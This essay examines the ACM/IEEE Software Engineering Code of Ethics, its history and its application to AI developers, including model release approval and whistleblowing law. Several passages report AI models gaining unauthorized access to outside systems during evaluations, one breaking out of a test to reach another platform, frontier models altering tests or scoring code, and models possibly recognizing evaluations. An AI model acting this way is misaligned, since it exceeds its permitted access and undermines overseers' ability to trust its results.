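# The ACM/IEEE Software Engineering Code of Ethics and the duties of AI developers

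## What the code says and how it came to put the public first

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, part of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, jointly developed the Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice (the Software Engineering Code). They approved version 5.2, the current text, in late 1998 and published it in 1999. It consists of a preamble and eight principles, each followed by numbered clauses that illustrate it. The code ranks the public interest, meaning the health, safety and welfare of the public, above the interests of an employer or client.

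The code does not mention artificial intelligence. But AI systems are software, and people now disagree about whether the code already states the duties of AI developers, whether it can change how they behave, and whether the law should license them instead.

### A code for a profession in the making

In the early 1990s both societies wanted software engineering to become a profession. In May 1993 the IEEE Computer Society's governors set up a committee to plan for this. The ACM's Council endorsed a commission on the subject the same year, and by January 1994 the two societies had a joint steering committee. Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson recount in *Software Engineering Code of Ethics* (1997) that the joint committee recommended standard definitions, an agreed body of knowledge, university curricula and ethical standards. It gave the ethical standards to a task force led by Donald Gotterbarn,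 a computer scientist at East Tennessee State University. Keith Miller and Simon Rogerson were the other members of the task force's executive committee.

In *How the New Software Engineering Code of Ethics Affects You*, Gotterbarn (1999) argued that software engineers need their own code because most other professions have one and, more importantly, because some of their duties are specific to their work. Everybody owes other people integrity and fairness, and every professional owes extra care to those affected by the work. But a code borrowed from another profession would not include duties such as testing and debugging software adequately. Developers had also long treated mistakes as normal ("All software has bugs"), and Gotterbarn (1999), in *Not All Codes Are Created Equal*, presented the code as the profession's announcement that this attitude was no longer acceptable.

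The task force studied existing codes, including those of the ACM, the IEEE, the British Computer Society and the National Society of Professional Engineers, and drafted its own over an email list. Michael Davis, a fellow of the ethics center at the Illinois Institute of Technology, took part and later interviewed other participants for a history, *Code Making: How Software Engineering Became a Profession*. The online discussion and revision took four years, according to the Internet Archive's description of the book.

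The first draft reached the steering committee in December 1996. The task force circulated a second from January to March 1997 and printed it that July in the bulletins of two ACM interest groups. Version 3.0 appeared in November 1997 in the magazines of both societies, with a ballot for readers, and a fourth draft reflected the replies. The fifth draft passed a formal IEEE technical review in September 1998. Version 5.2 then passed a legal review and went to the two societies for approval.

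Accounts differ on when the ACM approved the code. Davis (2007) writes in *Eighteen rules for writing a code of professional ethics* that the ACM's Executive Council approved it on October 19, 1998. Gotterbarn puts the ACM's approval in November and the IEEE Computer Society's in December. Davis gives a more exact date, while Gotterbarn wrote within about a year of the event, but the difference does not affect the code's text. Computer, the IEEE Computer Society's magazine, published version 5.2 in October 1999. An IEEE Computer Society (2016) press page dated January 14, 2016 contains the words "recently approved", but it appears to be the original announcement under a new date.

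Reviewers of the drafts disagreed most about what kind of document the code should be. Some wanted a short, inspiring text because they believed decent engineers need only be pointed in the right direction. Others wanted rights and duties spelled out in full, and one wanted a measure for every imperative, including the exact number of tests that would count as adequate. According to Gotterbarn, any imperative that satisfied one group was unacceptable to the other. The task force compromised by writing two versions, a short one that states only the principles and a full one that includes the clauses. It rejected requests to include technical rules, such as mandatory path testing for any program above a certain complexity score. Techniques improve every year and revising the code takes at least a year, so a code full of such rules would have been out of date the day it was approved.

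Reviewers also wanted some clauses loosened and others tightened. A few thought that getting to market first justified abandoning professional standards, but clause 3.06 allows engineers to depart from those standards only "when ethically or technically justified". Many more reviewers wanted to close loopholes. Most reviewers of the clause on reporting errors asked the task force to delete the word "significant", so that nobody could avoid reporting a large number of errors by calling them all minor. Another change replaced "fair and truthful" with "fair and avoid deception", which also covers engineers who say nothing false but leave out an important fact.

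### From Product first to Public first

The most visible change came between version 3.0 and version 5.2. The 1997 draft opened with Product, followed by Public, Judgment, and Client and Employer. The approved text opens with Public, followed by Client and Employer, Product, and Judgment. Management, Profession, Colleagues and Self kept their places at the end. In *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, published in Communications of the ACM, the drafters explained that engineers should consider their obligations in the new order, and that the obligation to the public is "the final arbiter in all decisions".

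Clause 2.07 of the 1997 draft already forbade engineers to put their own interest, or that of an employer, client or user, ahead of the public's. The draft therefore did not place products above people, and the reordering made the public's existing priority obvious.

The preamble changed more deeply. In the draft by Gotterbarn and colleagues, an engineer in doubt was to consider what "informed, respected, and experienced peers" would probably judge the most ethical course, and to depart from it only for profound reasons. The approved preamble drops this sentence and, in its place, makes the public's health, safety and welfare the "primary" concern in every such judgment.

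Two smaller edits softened some of the duties owed to the public, even as the public moved to the head of the code. The drafters did not mention either edit in their announcements. The flat prohibition in the old clause 2.07 became clause 1.02, under which engineers "moderate" the various private interests "with the public good", a verb that leaves room for balancing. The approved clauses on the public also follow "shall, as appropriate", where the 1997 clauses followed "shall" alone. Gotterbarn mentions that some reviewers feared a legalistic reading of the rules, which may explain the changes.

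### The eight principles

The full text, on the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* page, has eighty clauses. They vary widely in importance, from rules against approving unsafe software to rules about sharing credit fairly.

Principle 1, Public, commits software engineers to "act consistently with the public interest". Clause 1.03 forbids them to approve software without a "well-founded belief" in its safety. They must also have good grounds to think that it does what its specifications require, has passed suitable tests and will not harm the environment or reduce people's privacy or quality of life. Clause 1.04 requires them to disclose actual or potential dangers to "appropriate persons or authorities". It is one of several clauses that relate to whistleblowing, the reporting of danger or wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command.

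Principle 2, Client and Employer, requires engineers to act in the "best interests" of their client and employer, "consistent with the public interest". They must be honest about the limits of their experience (2.01) and promptly tell the client or employer if they think a project is likely to fail or prove too expensive (2.06).

Principle 3, Product, is the longest, with fifteen clauses, and the closest to daily work. Its aim is "the highest professional standards possible". Clause 3.10 calls for adequate testing, debugging and review, and clause 3.09 for realistic estimates of cost, schedule and quality, with an assessment of their uncertainty. Clause 3.15 holds maintenance to the same standard as new development. The drafters explained in Communications of the ACM that new development usually gets a broad corporate review, whereas often only people close by look at maintenance work, so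 its quality depends more on the engineer's own professionalism.

Principle 4, Judgment, requires "integrity and independence". Engineers must temper technical judgments by "the need to support and maintain human values" (4.01) and disclose conflicts of interest they cannot avoid (4.05).

Principle 5, Management, applies to those who lead software engineers. They must not ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code (5.11) or "punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project" (5.12). The 1997 draft had no counterpart to clause 5.12.

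Under Principle 6, Profession, engineers advance the "integrity and reputation" of software engineering, again only as far as the public interest allows. Under clause 6.07, they must avoid both false claims about their software and claims that could reasonably be thought "speculative, vacuous, deceptive, misleading, or doubtful". Under Principle 7, Colleagues, they should be "fair to and supportive of" the people they work with, which includes crediting colleagues' work fully (7.03) and giving their concerns a fair hearing (7.05).

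Principle 8, Self, commits software engineers to "lifelong learning", including knowledge of the standards and law that govern their work (8.05). It also forbids unfair treatment because of "irrelevant prejudices" (8.07). The drafters left this clause open-ended so that it could cover new social concerns.

### When duties conflict

Some of the code's eighty clauses are bound to conflict. Gotterbarn thought many earlier codes failed in such cases because they listed rules of equal priority and offered little or no help in choosing between them. The Software Engineering Code ranks the well-being of the public above loyalty to the employer or the profession.

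The Code puts the public first mainly by attaching conditions to the other duties. Under Principle 2, engineers have a duty to their employer only as far as the public interest permits. They keep confidential information private where doing so is consistent with the public interest and the law (2.05). They promote no interest adverse to their employer "unless a higher ethical concern is being compromised", in which case they inform the employer or another appropriate authority (2.09). In older-sounding language, the 1997 draft required engineers to "always act in professional matters as faithful agents and trustees", but it also made this duty subject to public health, safety and welfare. Even the duty to obey the law has an exception for rare circumstances in which compliance would be inconsistent with the public interest (6.06).

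Suppose an engineer works on software for hospital infusion pumps, and her manager wants her to approve it before the dosage tests are complete. Principle 2 requires her to serve her employer's interests, and clause 3.01 requires her to strive for a reasonable schedule. But clause 1.03 allows her to approve the software only if she has a well-founded belief that it is safe, and she cannot have that belief yet. She therefore withholds approval despite the schedule and reports the problem. A manager who keeps pressing her breaches clause 5.11.

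Few cases are this clear. In the others, under the preamble, engineers should consider broadly who is affected by their work and whether they and their colleagues are treating other people with due respect. They should also ask how the public would view their decision "if reasonably well informed", how it will affect "the least empowered", and whether an ideal professional would act as they propose to.

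Because the condition is a reasonably well-informed public, an engineer cannot take comfort in outsiders' ignorance of a defect, and need not give way to alarm based on a misunderstanding. The question about the least empowered guards against treating the public interest as whatever suits most people or the most influential ones. In the pump case, the least empowered person is the patient, who cannot inspect the software and probably did not choose it.

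These questions have limits, though. An engineer must analyze the effect on the least empowered, but no clause specifies how much that effect should count. The code clearly ranks the public's welfare above the employer's interests, but this ranking helps much less when a product would benefit many members of the public and harm a few, since both groups are part of the public.

The words "as appropriate" introduce the clauses of the first seven principles, and "continually endeavor to" introduces those of the eighth. A qualifier of this kind was hard to avoid. Reviewers had objected that only a project manager could ensure an appropriate method for a whole project, as clause 3.05 requires, and a junior programmer can hardly be held responsible for a company's budget. But it leaves the first decision about what is appropriate to an engineer whose employer may be pressing for a release.

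According to its preamble, the code is "not a simple ethical algorithm that generates ethical decisions". Its principles and clauses are not exhaustive, so an engineer cannot defend a harmful act by pointing out that no clause forbids it. Nor may anyone use one part in isolation to justify an error, for example by citing the confidentiality clause as a reason to conceal a danger. When standards conflict, the engineer has to act in the way most consistent with the spirit of the whole code. The preamble leaves room for conscientious people to reach different decisions from the same clauses.

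### Whom the code binds

The preamble defines software engineers as people who take part in or teach any stage of work on software systems, from analysis and specification through design, development and testing to certification and maintenance. The principles also cover managers, educators and policy makers in the profession, as well as its trainees and students. The obligations apply to "anyone claiming to be or aspiring to be a software engineer", whether or not they belong to either society.

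These formulas do not quite match, because a person who tests software all day contributes to the work even if they never claim to be a software engineer. The gap matters for AI developers, the people who design, train, test or approve the release of AI systems, because many of them call themselves researchers or scientists. The definition by work covers much of what they do, but the phrase about claiming and aspiring would let some of them say that the code isn't addressed to them. The definition by work seems closer to the drafters' purpose, since the preamble derives the obligations from the engineer's humanity, the care owed to people affected by the work and the nature of the practice, none of which depends on a job title.

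The code is odd in that two societies prescribe duties for people who have never joined them. They have little means of holding nonmembers to it, and Gotterbarn conceded in 1999 that no realistic sanctions existed. Some employment contracts already included the code by then, so people who signed them had promised their employer to follow it. The drafters also expected to work with licensing bodies, and Texas had just recognized software engineering as a discipline in which it could license engineers.

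The Software Engineering Code is separate from the ACM's own Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct (the ACM Code), though the two are easy to confuse. According to an introductory note to a repost of *The Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, the Software Engineering Code applies to all software engineers, whether or not they belong to the ACM, while the ACM Code applies to all ACM members, whatever their profession. A programmer who belongs to no professional body is therefore covered only by the Software Engineering Code.

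The ACM (2018) updated the ACM Code in July 2018, for the first time since 1992, to address advances in computing technology and its spread through society. The Software Engineering Code has had no such update. The copy on the IEEE Computer Society's site on 23 November 2026 had no version number, but its wording matched version 5.2. No revision appears to be under way.

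## The view that the code already states AI developers' duties

On one view, the code needs no revision for AI. Its clauses describe what engineers owe the public in terms general enough to cover software that nobody had in mind when the code was approved in 1999, so a separate code for AI developers would mostly repeat them. *The Public Is the Priority* (Gotterbarn and Miller, 2009) gives the best worked example for this view, although it is not about AI developers. It applies the code to an imaginary product.

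### The falsified radar

A company sells the police and the military a radar that sees through brick and concrete. The radar can image a target behind a wall from up to 100 meters away, accurate to 10 centimeters, and is the company's most profitable product line. The company now assigns the radar's lead programmer to write software for a device that shifts the target's apparent position by several meters without alerting the radar's user. The company could then sell the radar to one customer and the device to that customer's adversaries. It tells the programmer to keep quiet about the project for reasons of national security.

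The programmer owes the employer loyalty but also has a duty to disclose dangers to the public. Gotterbarn and Miller resolve the conflict by following the code, which ranks the public above the employer, but they preserve as much of the loyalty as they can. The programmer can consult managers, get a second opinion from an ethics adviser or a lawyer, and go to the executives. If the company still insists on endangering the public, the programmer must take the matter outside the company, even against its interests.

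Gotterbarn and Miller call this decision straightforward, though they admit that the consequences for the programmer might be catastrophic. They make the order of the steps clear but never name the outside body. For a secret military project, it matters a great deal whether the programmer goes to a government inspector with a security clearance or to a newspaper. Gotterbarn and Miller also count people on both sides of the wall as members of the public, including those the radar targets, some of whom the device might save, and anyone a misdirected weapon might hit. The deception probably decides the case, since a police officer who trusts the false image may fire into the wrong room.

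Gotterbarn and Miller's two real cases bear more directly on AI. At a cancer institute in Panama, radiotherapy planning software accepted data in several ways but ran safety checks on only some of them, and its plans looked the same whether or not it had run the checks. Twenty-eight patients received overdoses, which contributed to 17 deaths. The manufacturer had disclaimed all responsibility for the accuracy of the calculations, but they reject this as a defense. They also argue that a specification can have flaws that a trained professional should notice before release, citing the flight-control software that put a Qantas jet into a steep dive in October 2008, injuring 51 people. In their view, an engineer who meets the specification and prints a warning may still have failed the public.

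### Approving a frontier model

Neither the code nor Gotterbarn and Miller discuss trained models, so applying the code to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, requires extrapolation. Suppose an engineer is one of the reviewers who decide whether to release a model, and her manager wants her to approve it. Like the engineer with the infusion pump, she needs a well-founded belief that the model is safe and meets its specifications before approving it (1.03).

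The code's requirement that software meet its specifications is hard to apply to frontier models. A tester can look up the correct dose for every setting of an infusion pump, but nobody has a complete list of correct behavior for a frontier model. Its developer trains it on data and feedback, and discovers much of what it can do only afterwards. Companies write partial substitutes, such as capability thresholds that trigger extra precautions, but people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, agreed with the AI company Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

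For a trained model, "meets specifications" can therefore mean only that, as far as tests show, the model stays within its developer's stated limits. Approval then depends mostly on the engineer's belief that the model is safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of the grounds for such a belief. Part of it concerns misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend. There, Anthropic argues from eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It lists as one limitation that models may recognize when they are being evaluated more often than the company believes.

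Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

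An engineer who had read both documents could have approved a model of that generation in good conscience. She could not have approved a much more capable successor on the same grounds, because its greater capability would have removed the main reason for thinking the risk low. She would have had to ask for better evidence or withhold her approval. So clause 1.03 guides her even without a complete specification. But it does not specify how small a chance of catastrophe counts as safe, and two conscientious engineers could read the same evidence and disagree about whether to approve the model.

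She would also have to consider how independent the review was. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto its publication, although the reviewers say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

A belief can also be well-founded and wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts from the company's cybersecurity evaluations. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. An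 engineer who believed at the start of August that there had been three incidents had decent grounds for her belief but was mistaken. Clause 6.08 makes engineers responsible for detecting, correcting and reporting errors, so her duty continues after she has signed off.

These incidents also show that clause 1.03 is ambiguous. All four happened during tests, when a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet. If "approve software" means approving it for release, the clause does not cover a test that harms outsiders. The phrase could also include the decision to start a risky test, and that reading fits the preamble's concern for everyone affected by the work. But an engineer under pressure to run the test might prefer the narrower reading. A code written for AI could remove the ambiguity.

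The ACM (2018) added a rule for machine learning when it revised its own code. Under principle 2.5, professionals should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently in use or not deploy it. A careful reader can derive much the same duty from clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code, so the ACM's rule mainly makes an existing duty explicit.

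### Responsibility for code that AI agents write

Under clause 1.01, engineers accept "full responsibility for their own work". This clause was easier to apply when people wrote the software. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, now write much of it, and the engineer might only approve the result.

Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 philosophical papers on AI agents to work out their implications for software teams. They point out that an agent adding a feature may also decide how long the feature keeps user data, whether personal details go into the logs and whether blind people can use the new screen. They conclude that approving a change is not the same as controlling it, because the developer who approves it may not notice that there was anything to decide.

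The developer's failure to notice would be a poor excuse under the code of ethics. Clause 4.02 allows engineers to endorse only documents that they agree with and have either supervised or are competent to judge. It seems natural to hold approvals of agent-written code to the same standard, but the volume of that code makes the standard harder to meet. In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) argue that people cannot feasibly inspect everything that agents produce, and that making them try would wear them out. They propose that engineers examine the evidence for relying on the code, such as how it meets the requirements and where the agent was uncertain, instead of examining all the code.

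Cheong and colleagues prefer to keep each change small enough for one person to read, have a second person review the sensitive ones, and record who approved what. Small changes give up some of the speed that makes agents attractive. Evidence is useful only if the agent has not tampered with it, and Cheong and colleagues cite reports of frontier models altering tests or scoring code to raise their own scores. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence when the agent could have edited it. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried their recommendations with software teams, and Aleti and colleagues offer a vision without data.

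The engineer can still take full responsibility for her own work here by answering for what the agent may do alone, which choices it must refer to a person, and who controls the tests. If she cannot make arrangements that justify her approval, clause 1.03 applies again and she should withhold it.

Neither paper cites the Software Engineering Code or the ACM Code, though both discuss the duties the Software Engineering Code covers. Two papers are a small sample, but they suggest that people who write about AI and software engineering can reach similar conclusions without the code. This is better evidence that the code's content is sound than that the code is influential.

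### When to report, and to whom

Suppose the engineer refuses to sign and the company prepares to release the model anyway. She has presumably told her manager why, as clause 2.07 requires for significant issues of social concern. Clause 1.04 also requires her to disclose the danger if she reasonably believes it exists, even if she can't prove it or show that anyone has broken a rule.

Confidentiality (2.05) and loyalty to the employer (2.09) do not justify her silence, and her manager must not punish her for speaking up (5.12).

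Clauses 6.12 and 6.13 cover significant violations of the code, such as pressing a developer to approve a model she believes is unsafe. Under clause 6.12, she should raise the violation with the people involved unless that would be impossible, counterproductive or dangerous. If it clearly would be, she should report the violation to the appropriate authorities under clause 6.13.

Gotterbarn and Miller treat these two clauses as steps to take in order, first inside the company and then outside. That is sensible advice in most cases, but clause 1.04 sets no order, so an engineer who sees an immediate danger could go straight to a regulator. The exception for danger excuses her only from confronting her colleagues. She must still report them, even if reporting could end her career, unless the words "as appropriate" at the head of the list can be read to excuse her.

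The ACM Code is more cautious. Its principle 1.2 requires professionals to report signs of risk and says they may need to blow the whistle if leaders do not act. But it also warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful" and tells them to assess the situation carefully first. The Software Engineering Code has no such warning and requires only that the engineer's belief be reasonable. The warning has some merit for AI, because even expert reviewers disagree about how dangerous a given model is, and a string of false alarms would lead regulators to ignore the next one. But the warning could also give a nervous employee a respectable reason to stay silent. Requiring reasonable belief already excludes capricious reports, so the ACM's warning adds most when an engineer is sincere but wrong.

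In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about this kind of reporting. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' risks that they need not share, and that confidentiality agreements stop employees from telling anyone except the companies themselves. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

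- to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to retaliate for such criticism through employees' vested pay;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization;
- to support open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

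Much of the letter in effect asks employers to permit what the Software Engineering Code already requires of engineers. This is good evidence that the duties themselves are not new, although the letter mentions neither that code nor the ACM Code. The fourth commitment goes further than either code. The Software Engineering Code refers to appropriate persons and authorities but does not specify whether these include the press or the public. Principle 1.7 of the ACM Code allows professionals to disclose confidential evidence of violations only to appropriate authorities. Hilton and colleagues accept that employees should first try an adequate anonymous channel, but want them to be free to go public where none exists.

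One of the signatories, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had already refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage OpenAI when he left the company in 2024. He risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers. Another signatory, Saunders, describes the threat to cancel equity as a powerful incentive to avoid talking about concerns in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

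Such a promise is harder to reconcile with the code than an ordinary confidentiality agreement. It can forbid criticism based on publicly known facts, and it could have kept Kokotajlo from speaking about dangers that clause 1.04 requires engineers to disclose. Managers who take money away from a former employee for voicing ethical concerns also violate clause 5.12. The code is clear here, but Kokotajlo had to risk his own money to follow it.

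### What the law protects

Critics can fairly object that the code requires people to take risks it cannot protect them from. Clause 5.12 forbids retaliation, but no tribunal hears complaints under it, and no licensing body supports an engineer who refuses to sign off. A defender can answer that a duty may be real even when fulfilling it is risky, as it is for a soldier or a nurse in an epidemic. That answer preserves the claim that the code states the duty, but it is less persuasive as a reason to rely on the code alone, so engineers' protection depends largely on the law.

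US federal law offers little protection to private employees who warn of dangers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Private employees are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. The paper gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Clause 1.04 would have required an engineer who reasonably believed there was such a danger to disclose it.

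California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, protects employees of frontier AI companies whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group of eligible employees. These protections don't cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety role, or a safety engineer who warns of a defect that might kill ten people, although the Software Engineering Code gives both a duty to speak.

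The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. They would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and they could report it inside or outside the company. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, this time including contractors. It was still a proposal in August. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September. Even if the act passed, clause 1.04 would remain broader, since it covers any potential danger to users or the environment, including dangers too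 vague or small to count as substantial and specific.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act, with effect from August 2, 2026. The directive covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They may go to a regulator without telling their employer first and, in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, they may go to the press. The EU therefore protects more people and more ways of reporting than California does. But the report must concern a breach of the rules or conduct that defeats their purpose, so an engineer who warns of a danger the AI Act allows may have no protection. The directive works through the national laws of the member states, and an engineer employed in San Francisco cannot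 rely on it.

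## The view that a code without enforcement changes little

Engineers who ignore the Software Engineering Code usually face no penalty, although those who follow it have legal protection in some places. Critics infer from the lack of penalties that the code changes little. They are largely right that nobody enforces it, but the evidence that it has little effect on engineers' behavior is much weaker.

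### What happens to someone who breaks the code

Gotterbarn, in *Software Engineering Ethics*, contrasts codes that carry legal weight, such as the Australian Computer Society's, with the Software Engineering Code, which relies on "normative pressures". These are presumably the disapproval of colleagues and the engineer's conscience. Clause 6.13 requires engineers to report violations, but no authority is responsible for hearing complaints under the code. An employer that has written the code into its contracts could enforce it, but the same employer may be pressing the engineer to break it.

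The ACM can penalize a member who breaks the Software Engineering Code only if the same conduct also breaks the ACM Code or one of the ACM's separate policies on publishing and harassment. In 2022, the chair of the ACM's ethics committee decided whether to pursue complaints under the ACM Code. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment, through bans on attending conferences or publishing, to expulsion. If a case went to the full ACM Council, three-fourths of its members had to agree on a penalty. The ACM updated its complaint procedure in March 2024, according to its *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* for 2023–24.

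Unless the update removed them, two of the 2022 rules make the procedure a poor fit for dangerous software. Complainants normally had to file within 180 days of the violation, and a defect can take longer than that to come to light. The ACM could also decline or postpone any case that was already in litigation or under government investigation. An AI system that killed people would probably lead to both, so the ACM could stay out of the most serious cases.

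The ACM rarely uses these powers. Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that the ACM had received 5 to 10 complaints a year under its Code since 2018, of which 2 to 5 were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate. Complaints about publishing misconduct numbered about 100 a year.

The best-known penalty also concerned publishing. According to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM, the Council voted unanimously in June 2021 to expel a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. He had leaked reviewers' names and scores to his student, arranged favorable reviews, and coerced the student into publishing a paper after the student warned that its results might be false. The ACM banned him from its publications until 2036.

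Such a ban can badly damage an academic career, but an engineer at an AI company might hardly notice it. Mittelstadt (2019) points out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that expulsion from the ACM or the IEEE does not stop anyone from practicing, because software engineers mostly do not need a license.

The ACM keeps most disciplinary proceedings confidential, so it may have disciplined members for harmful software without outsiders knowing. Confidentiality protects people whom the ACM clears, but it also prevents engineers from using past cases to learn how the ACM applies its rules. When the ACM considered disclosing more in 2023, a law firm warned that doing so carried a significant risk of defamation claims.

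### The 2018 experiment

The claim that codes don't change behavior in software engineering rests largely on one experiment. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) presented 63 students and 105 professionals with 11 vignettes describing ethical dilemmas. The students were undergraduates who took part for extra course credit. The professionals were US developers with at least five years' experience, recruited through a survey company.

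All participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told one randomly assigned group that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other group that the backbone was the ACM Code, and showed it a short version with a link to the full text. For each vignette, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

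The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals. The researchers adjusted for the number of tests, since 11 comparisons can easily produce a false positive. They also tracked whether students had opened the code or spent at least 30 seconds on the introductory page. Excluding the two students who had done neither did not change the result.

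One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to limit their emissions only when they detected an inspection. Participants had to decide whether to write such software:

| Group | Would write it | Unsure | Chose the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals with the code | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| Professionals without it | 21 | 3 | 32 |
| Students with the code | 5 | 1 | 23 |
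| Students without it | 7 | 3 | 24 |

McNamara and colleagues label the two actions in their counts only A and B, but the students' answers show that A meant writing the software. Nineteen students recognized the scandal, and none of them would write the software. If B had meant writing it, all 19 would have chosen A or "unsure", but only 16 students in total did.

Among the professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code would write the software, against 38% of those who had not. Chance easily explains the five-point gap. It is more troubling that, across both groups, 40% of these experienced developers were willing to cheat an emissions test, although 100 of the 105 said that ethical behavior was definitely or probably important for success in an organization.

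Students who recognized the Volkswagen scandal were significantly less willing to write the software than the other 44 students, 12 of whom said they would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that notorious cases might influence developers where a code does not. That is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, or may have guessed which answer looked better. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, too few to check whether the pattern held among professionals.

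The headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, is stronger than the data support. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was roughly 27 percentage points or more. That figure assumes the usual 5% significance level and ignores the adjustment for multiple tests, an adjustment that makes detection harder. If the code had persuaded a third of the developers willing to write the cheating software to refuse, the experiment would probably have missed the effect. On one vignette about intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same action, but the difference was not statistically significant.

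The comparison group had also read an appeal to ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that appeal. Participants read the text briefly, with no training or discussion, and reported what they would do in an imaginary job. The students read a draft of the 2018 ACM Code and the professionals read the final version, but neither group read the Software Engineering Code. Both codes put the public first, so the result might also apply to the Software Engineering Code, although its clauses are more specific.

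No one appears to have published a replication. Four years after the original study, *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still cited its result. It also cited a study of three Finnish healthcare startups whose developers sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way to act on them. Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no effect.

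A meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites gives critics better evidence. It found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behavior, and that codes made a difference only when organizations built them into their culture and enforced them. Organizations that enforce their codes probably differ from others in many ways, so this does not prove that enforcement causes the improvement. But it suggests that a code on a professional society's website will do little if an employer has never mentioned it.

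### Whether there is anything definite to enforce

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, argue that codes fail because they leave too much undecided, a problem unrelated to punishment. Most codes endorse both privacy and transparency, for example, but past a certain point a designer can increase one only by reducing the other. An app that tracks professional athletes to catch doping may reasonably intrude on privacy much more than a navigation app, but the designer of either app cannot determine from a list of values how much intrusion is acceptable.

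Gogoll and colleagues expect some engineers to respond to this vagueness by picking whichever value justifies what they already want to do, and others to become indifferent or trust their gut feeling. They also expect teams to check their values only after finishing the design. They base these predictions on the nature of values, not on observations of engineers, and deliberately leave aside whether codes work in practice.

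Their objection applies less to the Software Engineering Code than to the 2018 ACM Code, which they quote and mistake for the two societies' joint code. The Software Engineering Code at least ranks the public interest above the employer's, and some of its clauses, such as the one on adequate testing, are fairly concrete. But the objection does hold where members of the public have conflicting interests, and the preamble states that the code is not an algorithm.

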